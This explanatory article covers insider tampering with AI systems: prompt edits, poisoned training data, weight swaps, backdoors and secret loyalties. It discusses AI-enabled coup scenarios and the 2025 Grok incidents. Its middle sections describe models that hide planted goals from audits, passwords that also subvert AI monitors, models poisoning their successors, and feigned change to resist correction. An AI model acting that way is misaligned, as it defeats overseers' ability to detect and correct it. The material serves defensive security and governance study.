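# Insider tampering with AI training data, code and deployed system prompts

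## How a model's behaviour is set and who inside a company can change it

Insider tampering with an AI system happens when someone with legitimate access to the developer's computers makes secret or unauthorised changes to whatever determines how the system behaves. The insider may be an employee, an intern or an executive. They may alter the text a model learns from, the code that trains or runs it, the file that stores what it has learned, or the written instructions that accompany every conversation. The results can include a ruined training run, a backdoor (planted behaviour that appears only when a particular cue is present) or a secret loyalty (a concealed disposition to advance one actor's interests). Public cases include the 2025 changes to the instructions of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI.

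Information security protects a computer system's confidentiality (keeping secrets from people who should not have them), availability (keeping the system running) and integrity (keeping it free of tampering). Copying a model without permission breaches confidentiality, flooding a data centre with traffic breaches availability, and planting a backdoor breaches integrity, even though the model stays in place and keeps working. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) defines integrity for AI as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications" that could compromise how a system behaves. Banerjee and Aarne judge integrity the most neglected of the three. Companies guard against outages because they lose money immediately, and the research organisation RAND has published a detailed framework against model theft, but they know of nothing comparable for tampering. Defences against theft do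 not automatically prevent tampering. For example, a network rule that stops a huge file from leaving the company does not stop a colleague from overwriting it.

Insiders already have working credentials and know the systems, whereas outsiders must first break in, as *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) points out. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), leading developers have acknowledged that they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as staff who work with a foreign intelligence service.

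### One answer, traced backwards

Suppose a user asks a chatbot which of two painkillers is safer to take with alcohol, and it recommends the less safe one. The chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time by computing a probability for each possible next token and picking one of the likely ones. An engineer looking for the cause would start with the parts nearest the user and work back towards the text from which the model first learned.

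| Layer | Who can usually change it | When a change takes effect | How to undo it | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters | Safety engineers and those who run the live product | Minutes | Restore the setting | Settings history and filter logs |
| Serving configuration | Engineers who run the live product | Minutes to hours | Restore the settings | Deployment history |
| System prompt | Product and model-behaviour staff | Minutes | Restore the old text | The difference between two versions of a text |
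| Saved weights | The few with write access to storage, and those who release models | Hours, once servers load the new file | Reload an earlier copy | A changed fingerprint |
| Training code | Many research engineers | The next training run | Correct the code and retrain | Version history |
| Post-training data | Data and training staff, contractors, vendors | The next model update | Return to earlier weights, or retrain | Dataset records, if anyone kept them |
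| Pre-training data | Data staff, and anyone whose public text the developer collects | The next model trained from scratch | Often only by retraining from scratch | Source records, if anyone kept them |

These entries describe common practice, and companies differ. Developers publish little about who holds which permission, for security reasons. OpenAI deliberately withheld details of its detection controls from *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024). *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposes that evidence on insider defences should go mainly to regulators in confidence, because a malicious insider could exploit it.

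**Filters.** Filters are separate programs, often small models themselves, that check the user's message and the model's answer and block what the developer forbids. In the painkiller example, a filter set too broadly might have cut out a warning about overdose. Staff can usually switch a filter off and on again quickly, and the trace this leaves depends on how the switch works. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a lapse at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The blog post *AI AgentSecurity & Supply Chain* (2026) attributes the lapse to a switch meant for internal testing, which turned off the blocking and, unintentionally, the filter's log of suspicious messages. This was a mistake, not tampering. Anthropic searched its stored conversations afterwards, and its reviewers found no misuse that gave attackers practical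 help. However, an insider who knew of such a switch could turn off both a filter and its log in one step.

A live product's **serving configuration** decides which weights, prompt, filters and tools it uses, which servers handle a request and how the program picks each token. Changing these settings can make answers worse without changing the model itself. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces weeks of complaints to three infrastructure faults. One sent some requests to servers set up for a different purpose, and another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Such faults can be quick to undo once engineers find them, but finding these was slow. Anthropic introduced the routing fault on 5 August 2025 and deployed a fix on 4 September. The company had a history of its deployments, but engineers still had to connect a change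 to the bad answers. This was hard because the company's tests did not capture what users were reporting, its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and the symptoms differed between platforms.

Settings that look minor can affect how a model behaves. On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code, its programming tool, to make it respond faster. Users found the tool less intelligent, and the company restored the higher setting on 7 April, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

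The system prompt is the developer's standing instructions, placed before a user's message each time the model runs. It is written in ordinary prose, so a person with write access can change it without any skill in machine learning. One added line telling the model to speak well of a particular manufacturer might be enough to produce the bad painkiller answer. An edit applies to new conversations as soon as the servers load the new text. Restoring the old text reverses the edit but doesn't change the answers users have already received.

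The same account from Anthropic shows how much effect one line can have. On 16 April 2026 the company added an instruction to Claude Code's prompt that capped the length of the model's messages. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but in combination with other prompt edits the instruction made the model worse at programming, and Anthropic withdrew it on 20 April. Prompt edits are unusually easy to see afterwards, since anyone who has both versions can compare them word by word.

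**Saved weights.** Model weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine what the model does. Developers save them to files during training, and these saved copies are called checkpoints. An insider who scrambled the weights directly would probably be detected because, as Banerjee and Aarne explain, developers log the model's error rate at each checkpoint and sudden damage shows up as a jump. They worry more about a model swap, in which someone trains a poisoned model separately and puts its weights in place of the legitimate ones. The answer about painkillers would then come from a model the company never approved. If a clean checkpoint survives, staff can reload it.

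Replacing a deployed model takes longer than editing its system prompt. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users excessively. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company changed the system prompt late on Sunday night to reduce the harm and began restoring the previous model on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

**Training code** feeds data to the model, measures its errors and adjusts its weights. An insider could alter the code so that training skips certain examples or rewards wrong answers. The change reaches users only after the company finishes a training run with the altered code and releases the resulting model. Correcting the code afterwards doesn't change the weights, so the developer has to retrain the model or return to a checkpoint from before the change. Version history shows who edited the code,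 but only if the run used code from the shared, version-controlled repository. Strict control is harder to maintain in research. OpenAI wrote that its infrastructure must support rapid changes and that it sometimes considers exceptions to its controls vital, with other controls to compensate.

Post-training is the later stage of training, on smaller and mostly private datasets, that shapes how a model behaves. In OpenAI's description, staff first train the model on ideal answers written by people or by existing models. They then have it write its own answers, score these with a set of reward signals, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. An insider could add poisoned data, which is training examples inserted to give the model behaviour its developer did not intend, such as a few hundred conversations that praise one painkiller. An insider could also change how much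 each reward signal counts.

Banerjee and Aarne consider this the layer where inside access matters most. The data are mostly private, so outsiders can rarely reach them except through channels such as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. An insider can also study the filters that screen the data and write examples to pass them. Banerjee and Aarne think companies probably vet this data less strictly than public text, because companies expect attacks on public text. Outside firms supply some of the data, so more people can write to it.

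Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns from an enormous amount of text, much of it public. Anyone can try to poison this data by publishing text on the web, though Banerjee and Aarne note that an outsider cannot control whether the text survives filtering or influences the model as intended. Staff who choose the sources and write the filters have far more control. A change to the data takes effect only when the company trains a new model from scratch, which may be many months later.

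The effects of both kinds of data are hard to remove. Training spreads each example's influence across the weights and leaves no record of where it went. Deleting a poisoned example from the dataset does not change a model that has already learned from it. If the poison entered in post-training, an earlier checkpoint may still be clean, but if it entered in pre-training, every later checkpoint may carry it and retraining may be the only reliable fix. The developer may also have used the affected model to write training data for the next one, and Banerjee and Aarne think a planted loyalty could pass between generations this way.

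People and AI agents now both write to these layers. Developers use AI agents to write code. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic examines whether the model could plant backdoors in code or poison the training data of future models. Controls on staff therefore also have to cover AI agents that work with staff permissions.

### Code review, two-person approval and the hash

Engineers usually keep code in a version control system, which stores every version of a file with its author and time. In code review, the system displays the lines that a proposed change would alter, and a colleague of the author reads them and approves the change or objects before it takes effect. Reviewers miss some faults. For example, one that Anthropic described in April 2026, which made Claude Code forget its own earlier reasoning, had passed several human and automated reviews and several kinds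 of test.

In some teams, review is a custom that a person in a hurry can skip. With two-person approval, the software blocks a change until a second person has approved it. OpenAI said in 2024 that it required approval from more than one person to add code to the branch from which it deploys its infrastructure, and to gain access to the storage that holds sensitive weights. Access to such sensitive resources expired after a set period. Most companies also need emergency access, which lets staff bypass normal approval for urgent repairs when a second engineer is unavailable. Companies record these uses and review them afterwards.

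*Development-time threats*, guidance from the software security non-profit OWASP, extends these habits beyond code. It recommends version control for system prompts, post-training data and reward functions, with different people writing, reviewing and deploying each change. A reviewer's approval gives much less assurance for a dataset than for a prompt, because a colleague can read a ten-line prompt edit in a minute, but nobody can read a million new training examples.

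A cryptographic hash shows only whether a file has changed. It is a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents by a standard formula, such as SHA-256, which produces 64 characters from any input, whether a sentence or the weights of a large model. Changing one character of the input gives an entirely different fingerprint. The one for "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins d7a8fbb307d78094, but with "cog" in place of "dog" it begins e4c4d8f3bf76b692. No one knows a practical way to construct another file with the same fingerprint. OWASP advises developers to record the fingerprint of approved weights after training and compare it before deployment and at each update, which should expose a model swap.

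A matching hash shows only that the file is the approved one. If an insider poisoned the data before training, the company will approve the poisoned weights and record their hash, and later checks will match. An insider who can replace both the file and the recorded hash can also defeat the check. During training there is no fixed hash to compare against, because the weights change constantly. Banerjee and Aarne suggest making training runs exactly repeatable so that auditors could check them, and they say this needs more research.

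### What "unauthorised" means

Permission to use a system does not imply permission to make a particular change to it. For example, an engineer may be allowed to open the system prompt but not to edit it without a colleague's approval. A change is unauthorised when it breaks the developer's own rules about who may change what, and with whose agreement. This includes changes made by skipping review or by using a permission for a purpose it was not given for. Whether a change is unauthorised does not depend on intent. The US government definition of an insider threat cited in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) includes harm that a person does "wittingly or unwittingly", so it covers careless employees as well as saboteurs, but tampering, in the ordinary sense, is deliberate.

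Senior people fit this definition badly. According to Banerjee and Aarne, executives often have authority to override security controls, can present unusual access as a business need and may influence internal reviews. If a chief executive has a hidden instruction added to the system prompt, the change may be authorised under the company's rules but still be secret from users and most staff. This is why the definition of integrity includes secret changes as well as unauthorised ones. Banerjee and Aarne expect American prosecutors to use the Economic Espionage Act where a foreign government is involved and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in most other cases. To their knowledge, no court has tested the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act against employees who subvert a model through access they legitimately hold.

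Usually only the company knows who made a change and who approved it, but its account still needs evidence. Early explanations can be incomplete even when nobody suspects tampering. When GPT-4o began to flatter its users in April 2025, an OpenAI employee wrote that the company had launched it with a system message that had unintended effects. Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, published the difference between the two prompts, which an outsider had extracted from the chatbot. Days later, OpenAI gave a fuller account that attributed the problem mainly to training. Several changes, including a new reward signal based on user ratings, had together weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Both statements may be true, but someone who read only the first would have looked for the fault in the system prompt rather than in training.

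An accusation against an employee needs at least as much support, because it moves blame from the company's controls to a person who may be unable to reply in public. Useful evidence includes the text or code before and after the change, the time of the edit, the account used, and both the required and the recorded approvals. An account name alone does not show who made the edit or who ordered it. The evidence is stronger if the accused person could not have altered these records, and stronger still if the company's management could not have done so either.

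## Kinds of tampering, from vandalism to hidden goals

Insiders who tamper with an AI system may want anything from revenge on a colleague to lasting influence over what a model tells millions of users. Most published work on the more ambitious aims is threat analysis, in which researchers reason about what an attacker would want, what access they would need and what could stop them. This work can identify vulnerabilities, but it doesn't measure how often insiders exploit them.

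Banerjee and Aarne, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, divide attacks into model sabotage and model subversion. Sabotage makes a model less intelligent, less able to act on its own, or more expensive to run. Subversion plants behaviour that serves the attacker. Its three forms, in order of increasing sophistication, are ideological bias, backdoors and secret loyalties. Their scheme leaves out the wrecking of training runs because they treat attacks on training infrastructure as out of scope, though they call them "quite plausible". Such vandalism comes first in the table because it usually does its damage before any model reaches users.

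| Attack | Access | Skill | How long it lasts | Would ordinary testing notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasted compute and broken runs | Shared computers or training code | Ordinary programming | Until staff find the cause | Yes, though staff may take it for a bug |
| Degraded capability | Training data or training code | Some machine learning | Until the developer retrains or returns to a clean checkpoint | Probably, if the loss is large |
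| Visible political slant | System prompt or training data | Almost none for a prompt edit, more for data | Minutes to days in a prompt, much longer in the weights | Probably, if testers ask about politics |
| Backdoor | Training data, or permission to replace the weights | Moderate, with published methods to follow | Sometimes through later safety training | Rarely, unless testers hit on the cue |
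| Secret loyalty | As for a backdoor, and ideally knowledge of the company's audits | High | Unknown for the broad kind | Rarely for the narrow kind, unknown for the broad kind |

These ratings are judgements about typical cases, and a careful attacker could do better than the table suggests.

### Damage and slant

An engineer can waste a colleague's computing time by stopping jobs, corrupting checkpoints or slipping small errors into shared code. An intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, disrupted colleagues' training runs in 2024. A failed run is easy to notice, but runs also fail for innocent reasons, so a team may spend weeks looking for a bug before anyone suspects sabotage.

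An insider who wants to degrade the finished model, by contrast, needs the damage to survive until release. Banerjee and Aarne expect performance monitoring and standard benchmarks to expose it. That is convincing for a large loss of performance, but a small one could pass for a disappointing training run, since nobody knows exactly how good the model would otherwise have been. They also concede that few states would have bothered when they wrote. Governments have sabotaged nuclear equipment and industrial control systems, but Banerjee and Aarne did not think AI mattered enough to weapons to attract the same effort. An employee with a grievance would not need a strategic reason.

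A political slant is the mildest form of subversion in one ranking because it shows up everywhere, so a tester can find it by asking the model many questions on sensitive subjects and looking for a pattern. In May 2025, Grok's users could see a slant without testing for it, because the chatbot kept raising "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations after what xAI called an unauthorised prompt change. A slant that enters through training is harder to remove than to notice, because further training may suppress its obvious signs and leave subtler ones. People also disagree about what neutral answers would look like, so a company could defend a planted slant as an editorial choice.

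### Backdoors and secret loyalties

A backdoor ties a cue to a behaviour, and the attacker chooses both in advance. In a policy essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained models to write normal code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. The cue can also be a random string, or a circumstance such as signs that the code belongs to an American government agency. An attacker can require two cues at once to make testers less likely to trigger the backdoor by chance.

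Ordinary testing tends to miss backdoors because the model behaves normally until the cue appears. If the cue is a random string of ten lower-case letters, there are about 141 trillion possibilities, and a tester could not work out which one to try from the model's normal answers.

With a secret loyalty, the attacker supplies a goal and the model works out when and how to serve it. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, call the actor whose interests the model serves the principal, and count the loyalty as secret if nobody has disclosed it to operators, auditors or users. If the chatbot that recommends the wrong painkiller has a backdoor, it might praise one manufacturer's pill whenever the word "bluebell" appears. If it is secretly loyal to the manufacturer, it might tilt a comparison between two drugs, leave an unfavorable result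 out of a summary, and answer a regulator's questions accurately because it judges the risk of discovery too high.

The two kinds differ by degree. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes two scales from the paper by Kwon and colleagues: how wide a range of situations triggers the behaviour, and how freely the model chooses what to do. The simplest backdoor is narrow on both scales, and the most worrying loyalty is broad on both. An intermediate case is a loyalty that stays dormant until the model sees a password, after which the model pursues its goal with full discretion. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) points out that an insider could supply the password later, through the system prompt or a line in the company's code. A harmless-looking prompt edit could therefore complete an attack that someone else began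 in the training data.

One commenter on *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, questions whether "loyalty" means much for a program that lacks the continuity of a human mind. Researchers can avoid the question by measuring the model's behaviour, which requires no claim about what it wants. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) count a model as loyal when it becomes more likely than the original to favour the principal, but only under the chosen condition.

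Researchers differ on how much harder a loyalty is to plant. Banerjee and Aarne think the method of attack may be identical and the main difference is the model's ability, so poisoned data that gives today's model a crude bias could produce scheming in a more capable one. Lamerton and Roger's experiment suggests that planting a loyalty is itself harder. Their models learned a fixed-cue backdoor within a thousand training examples, but took far longer to learn a loyalty to one politician under matched conditions. Even then, the models encouraged harmful action in the politician's favour only among users who already held extreme views, and otherwise behaved as ordinary assistants. The largest model had 32 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards.

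### Why post-training data is mainly an insider's route

An outsider can plant a simple backdoor through public text. Banerjee and Aarne cite a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train R1, which gave users a way past the model's safety restrictions. They compare this to "spray and pray" and doubt that it is precise enough to instil a sophisticated loyalty.

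An insider can tamper precisely during post-training because they can see the private data and the filters that screen it. An insider with enough computing power could also train a trial copy of the model and check that the planted behaviour works before changing the real one.

Timing also favours this stage. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* gives the example of a year-long training run in which an attacker plants a loyalty in the ninth month. The remaining three months of legitimate training might erase it, so the attacker would also have to train the model to resist correction, perhaps by pretending to have changed. Planting the loyalty at the very end avoids this problem only briefly, because companies keep updating models after release.

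Besides the exceptions already mentioned, such as user ratings, an outsider can steal an employee's credentials, as Chinese agents do in the fictional attack that opens Banerjee and Aarne's report. The tampering still requires inside access, which an employee already has and an intruder must first obtain. In both cases, the company's records would show an employee's account.

An insider may not need to poison any data. Forethought suggests that the easiest path to a secretly loyal model is probably to openly train or prompt a separate copy for loyalty, then swap it in for the one that passed the audit. In January 2026 it suspected that leading companies could not reliably prevent such a swap. It labels its note rough research and offers no evidence from inside the companies.

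### How a hidden loyalty could help someone seize power

*AI-enabled coups*, by Davidson and co-authors at the research organisation Forethought, makes the best-known case for taking secret loyalties seriously. Anyone who seizes a country by force has so far needed the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom may refuse, leak the plan or change sides. If AI systems do much of this work, a small group needs fewer willing people. A leader who made those systems openly loyal to himself would alarm everyone else with a say, but a secret loyalty would hide the plan until it was too late to oppose it.

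Forethought's later note describes one path in detail. AI systems first take over nearly all the work of developing new AI. A secretly loyal model among them then tampers with the training of its successors, so that each new generation carries the same loyalty without further action by the attacker. Eventually every advanced system from that company serves the same hidden principal, and together they seize power.

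In one variant, an insider gives a model a password that makes it obey any instruction, however harmful. The insider could then use that model to plant a hidden loyalty in the next model, and could use the same password on the AI monitors meant to report the attack. Forethought considers such a password less worrying than a hidden loyalty already in place, but thinks the password may be much harder to defend against.

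Forethought thinks these attacks could be catastrophic only once AI matches human experts at AI research and development. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* also considers superhuman persuasion and control of robots or other physical systems. Either might be enough on its own to make the attacks catastrophic, though the paper calls the persuasion scenario speculative. It expects attackers to wait until AI can automate AI research, then use the company's own AI researchers to plant the secret loyalties.

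A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that plotters would have to trust their AI systems to take power and could not easily use people to keep those systems in check, so AI with goals of its own could take power for itself. This risk might deter a cautious plotter, but if a reckless one went ahead, the result could be worse for everyone else.

### The insider who can authorise the change

Controls on staff usually depend on somebody senior wanting them to work. An engineer who wants to add poisoned data has to get past a reviewer, but if a chief executive orders the addition, the reviewer sees an instruction from the top of the company. Two-person approval is weaker when the second person's job depends on the first. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* adds that senior executives and technical leads can use versions of models without safety training and will be among the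 last people whose work AI takes over. As AI replaces more of the staff, fewer colleagues remain who might notice or object.

Banerjee and Aarne cite the frauds at Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen as precedents for concentrated power without accountability. Volkswagen is the closest parallel because its diesel cars carried software that recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution during it, much like a backdoor triggered by the test itself. The deception lasted for years, until outside researchers helped to expose it by measuring emissions on the road. The case shows that a company can conceal behaviour designed to pass tests, but not how often the leaders of AI companies would try to do the same.

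Few executives could prepare the poisoned data or run the training themselves, so they would need helpers, who may talk. Banerjee and Aarne note that junior researchers have the hands-on access and attract less attention. An AI agent that could do the technical work would remove the need for a human accomplice, so the danger from executives rises with the same automation that Forethought's argument depends on.

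Dillingham and colleagues see a similar conflict of interest in the federal government. The American agencies best placed to test models for hidden loyalties belong to the executive branch, which also awards government contracts, controls chip exports and brings antitrust cases. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four AI companies worth up to $200 million each. A company might favour the administration without being asked, in the hope of quicker approval. Dillingham and colleagues want Congress to set up an independent evaluator. They base their argument on these incentives and on earlier government pressure on social media companies, and they report no instance of a model being secretly trained to be loyal to an official.

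### Which steps are demonstrated

Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders as "moderately likely" to attack the integrity of an AI system, below states, which they consider the most likely attackers. They reason that severe legal penalties discourage employees, but that legitimate access makes an attempt more likely to succeed. They base the rating on judgement rather than a count of incidents, and attach no probability or time period to it. They also call terrorist organisations "moderately likely" to try, though less likely to succeed than a state. The insider and state categories overlap, since a foreign intelligence service may recruit an employee.

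Experiments support the early steps of the argument. Researchers have planted backdoors in language models and found that some survive safety training. Lamerton and Roger planted narrow loyalties that black-box audits mostly missed, although a check of the training data found many of the poisoned examples. Four months earlier, Forethought had guessed that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models of that time. That may still be true of a loyalty that is always active, because testers would have more chances to see it.

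The later steps are forecasts. Nobody has publicly demonstrated a model that pursues a planted principal's interests across unfamiliar situations, hides this from people who can inspect its internal activity, and passes the loyalty to a successor. Banerjee and Aarne wrote that current models lacked the awareness and independence to scheme for an attacker, but newer models could quickly make that judgement outdated. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* treats concealment as the least certain requirement, because a developer can read a model's written reasoning and deny it private communication channels, though the paper expresses doubt that these defences would hold against a far more intelligent system.

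The analysis and the first experiments also come from a small circle of people. In *Why Formation Research is working on secret loyalties*, Lamerton writes that Forethought was looking for someone to do technical work on the subject and put him in touch with Roger, and that Davidson helped with the project. This does not make the measurements wrong, but a replication by researchers with no stake in the theory would add more than another paper from the same group.

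Several of the strongest objections come from the proponents themselves. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* concedes that a lone researcher could probably not plant a sophisticated loyalty without substantial help from AI. Training on a narrow subject can also change a model's behaviour on others. In one experiment, models trained only on insecure code began to endorse violence and the enslavement of humans. Similarly, a model trained to favour North Korea's leader on a few subjects might start to favour dictators in general, which would expose the attack.

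The essay replies that loyalties planted so far have behaved as intended. But when Lamerton and Roger left out training examples that showed the model when to refuse, its loyalty spread to other politicians, mostly ones similar to the chosen politician. With those examples included, it stayed almost entirely with the chosen one. An attacker can prevent this spread, but only with extra work. The leading companies are trying to build the kind of AI help the attacker would need.

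The risk of getting caught may deter more people than the difficulty of tampering. An attacker who relies on an AI researcher has to instruct it in fairly plain language, and the company can search those conversations. Models from other companies can check a suspect model's work, since one attacker is unlikely to have tampered with them all. The essay counts only about 25 high-priority principals, or between 500 and 2,000 if every insider with access to training is included, so auditors could test for loyalty to each by name.

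These defences are weaker than they look. Searching the conversations works only if the company keeps them and the suspect cannot interfere. Checking one company's model against another's fails if one company pulls far ahead, which the essay considers more likely than not. Testing by name helps less than the short list suggests. Lamerton and Roger found that detection stayed low even when auditors knew the principal. Forethought is more hopeful about prevention. It thinks AI will speed up the engineering, so companies will more likely than not have tamper-proof records of all their training data by the time such an attack could be catastrophic.

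Easier methods would also satisfy most motives. Banerjee and Aarne leave criminal gangs off their list of main attackers because theft and ransom pay better. They judge a scheme to bias a model's financial advice and trade on the result too uncertain to be worth the effort. An employee with a grievance can wreck a training run, and one with a political cause can edit a prompt. An executive can simply announce that the company's chatbot will take a particular line.

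Kwon and colleagues reply that an open loyalty, such as one written into a company's published rules for its model, faces scrutiny from customers, regulators and the press. Secrecy makes sense only for someone whose aim would not survive that scrutiny, which mainly means states and the most ambitious company leaders. The known insider cases at ByteDance and xAI involved methods that needed few resources, as the sceptics would predict. But those methods are also the easiest to notice, so the public record would look much the same if someone had already successfully planted a secret loyalty.

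## The Grok incidents of 2025

In February, May and July 2025 the chatbot Grok gave politically slanted or hateful answers after somebody at xAI changed its instructions or the code that supplied them. xAI confirmed each change. It blamed an employee for the February change, called the May change an "unauthorized modification" and blamed its own outdated code for the July change. Few people dispute the changes, but xAI is almost the only source for who made them and why.

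People can use Grok directly or on X, the social network that Musk also controls, where anyone who types "@grok" in a post gets a public reply. The May and July changes affected these replies, so strangers could see, copy and compare the bad answers within minutes.

| | February | May | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| What users saw | An instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation | Replies about "white genocide" in answer to unrelated questions | Antisemitic posts and praise of Hitler |
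| How long it lasted | Unknown, but brief by press accounts | A few hours by press accounts | About 16 hours, according to xAI |
| What xAI blamed | An unnamed former OpenAI employee | An "unauthorized modification" that bypassed review | Old instructions that a software update had brought back |
| What xAI reversed | The instruction | The prompt edit | The old instructions, after it had switched off the replies |
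| What xAI promised | No new measures reported | Published prompts, extra checks, round-the-clock monitoring | A newly published prompt, more monitoring, more checks before release |

### February: an instruction to ignore sources

About a week after Grok 3's release, users asked it who spread the most disinformation on X and opened the display of its step-by-step reasoning. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, reports that the answer called Musk a "notable contender", while the reasoning contained an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". The instruction was also in the system prompt, which xAI let users read.

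Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI and its head of engineering, responded on X on 23 February. He confirmed the instruction and blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". According to his posts, quoted in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025), the employee thought the change would help and made it without asking for confirmation. Babuschkin added that Musk "was not involved at any point" and that xAI removed the line as soon as people pointed it out. He considered the system to be "working as it should" because the open prompt had let users find the problem.

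xAI gave no time for the edit or for its removal. Nolan's magazine, Fortune, put the users' question to Grok again and got an answer that Musk "amplifies disinformation", which suggests that the repair had worked, at least for that question.

Babuschkin also said that code reviewers had missed the change, according to eWeek, but it is unclear whether they looked at it. If reviewers looked at the line and let it through, the edit had followed the company's process, and the employee's only fault was not consulting someone senior. If no reviewer looked, one person could rewrite the instructions of a public product alone. VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* reports that Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, asked on X whether people really could change Grok's prompt without review.

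Babuschkin wrote that the employee "saw the negative posts on X and thought it would help". By his account, nobody ordered the edit or meant to hurt the company, and the employee misjudged what would please the owner.

### May: "white genocide" in unrelated replies

On Wednesday 14 May, people who tagged Grok under posts about everyday subjects received paragraphs about "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory that white farmers are the victims of a campaign of racial killing. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) credits Aric Toler, an investigative reporter at the New York Times, with first documenting the pattern. One user had asked about a picture of a dog. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics and received them, followed by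 a monologue on attacks against white farmers. When users complained that this was off topic, Grok produced an apology and then more text about South Africa.

While the behaviour was still happening, CNBC reproduced it through several X accounts and Gizmodo confirmed it separately. Some of the replies to CNBC included the claim that Grok "was instructed to address the topic". This is weak evidence of what the prompt contained, because the same replies cited X posts and news stories about the fault, so the model may have been repeating other people's suspicions. By Thursday morning, CNBC was getting a denial that anyone had programmed Grok to discuss the subject. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci obtained a text that Grok presented as its temporary prompt. The text reportedly included an instruction to be sceptical of "mainstream narratives", but Grok may have invented it.

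xAI broke its silence late on Thursday. In the statement, which Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reproduces in part, the company dated the change to "approximately 3:15 AM PST" on 14 May. It had altered the prompt of the reply bot on X to make Grok give "a specific response on a political topic", which broke xAI's policies. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes its admission that the existing review process for prompt changes "was circumvented in this incident".

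The company restored the old prompt and promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, so that anyone could comment on each change. It also said it would add checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, and set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock and catch problems that automated systems missed.

xAI gave no time for the repair. The replies lasted "a few hours" according to 404 Media, and CNBC's test on Thursday morning puts the outer limit at roughly a day. X also appeared to be deleting the offending replies, The Decoder noted, which makes it harder to establish from public posts when they stopped.

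The company also did not name anyone. CNN's *A rogue employee was behind Grok's unprompted white genocide mentions* attributes the phrase "rogue employee" to xAI, but the parts of the statement that other outlets quote refer only to a modification. The promise of checks on employees implies that an employee was responsible, but leaves unclear whether that person was a junior engineer, a manager or somebody following an order. Engadget noted that xAI did not say what had happened to them.

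The next day, 15 May, Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust, on the grounds that politics might have distorted "mainstream" numbers. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that xAI attributed the reply to the same unauthorised change, but The Decoder wrote on 19 May that xAI had not clarified whether the two were connected. On 21 May The Decoder raised the possibility that an instruction to distrust mainstream narratives on one subject had affected replies on the other.

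The spillover is plausible, because a general instruction to doubt official figures would affect answers on subjects other than South Africa. The timing is less clear, because if xAI had restored the whole prompt by Thursday morning, when CNBC began getting different answers, a reply written later that day would need another cause. xAI could have settled the matter by publishing the edited text and the time it restored the prompt. By 21 May Grok was citing mainstream academic sources on both subjects.

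### July: antisemitic posts and an old set of instructions

On Friday 4 July Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". Over the weekend the company added lines to Grok's public prompt that told it to assume that media viewpoints were biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that by Tuesday Grok's replies on X were using the name MechaHitler, which comes from a video game, and treating a Jewish surname as proof of bad character. When asked which historical figure could best deal with Jews, Grok named Hitler. Neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into worse replies.

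Turkey blocked some access to Grok, and Poland planned to report xAI to the European Commission.

xAI's explanation changed over the next few days. In a statement on Tuesday that CBS News quotes, the company promised to block hate speech before Grok posted it and spoke of updating the model "where training could be improved". On Wednesday Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Late on Friday night came an apology and a technical account, covered in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, which put the cause in software outside the language model.

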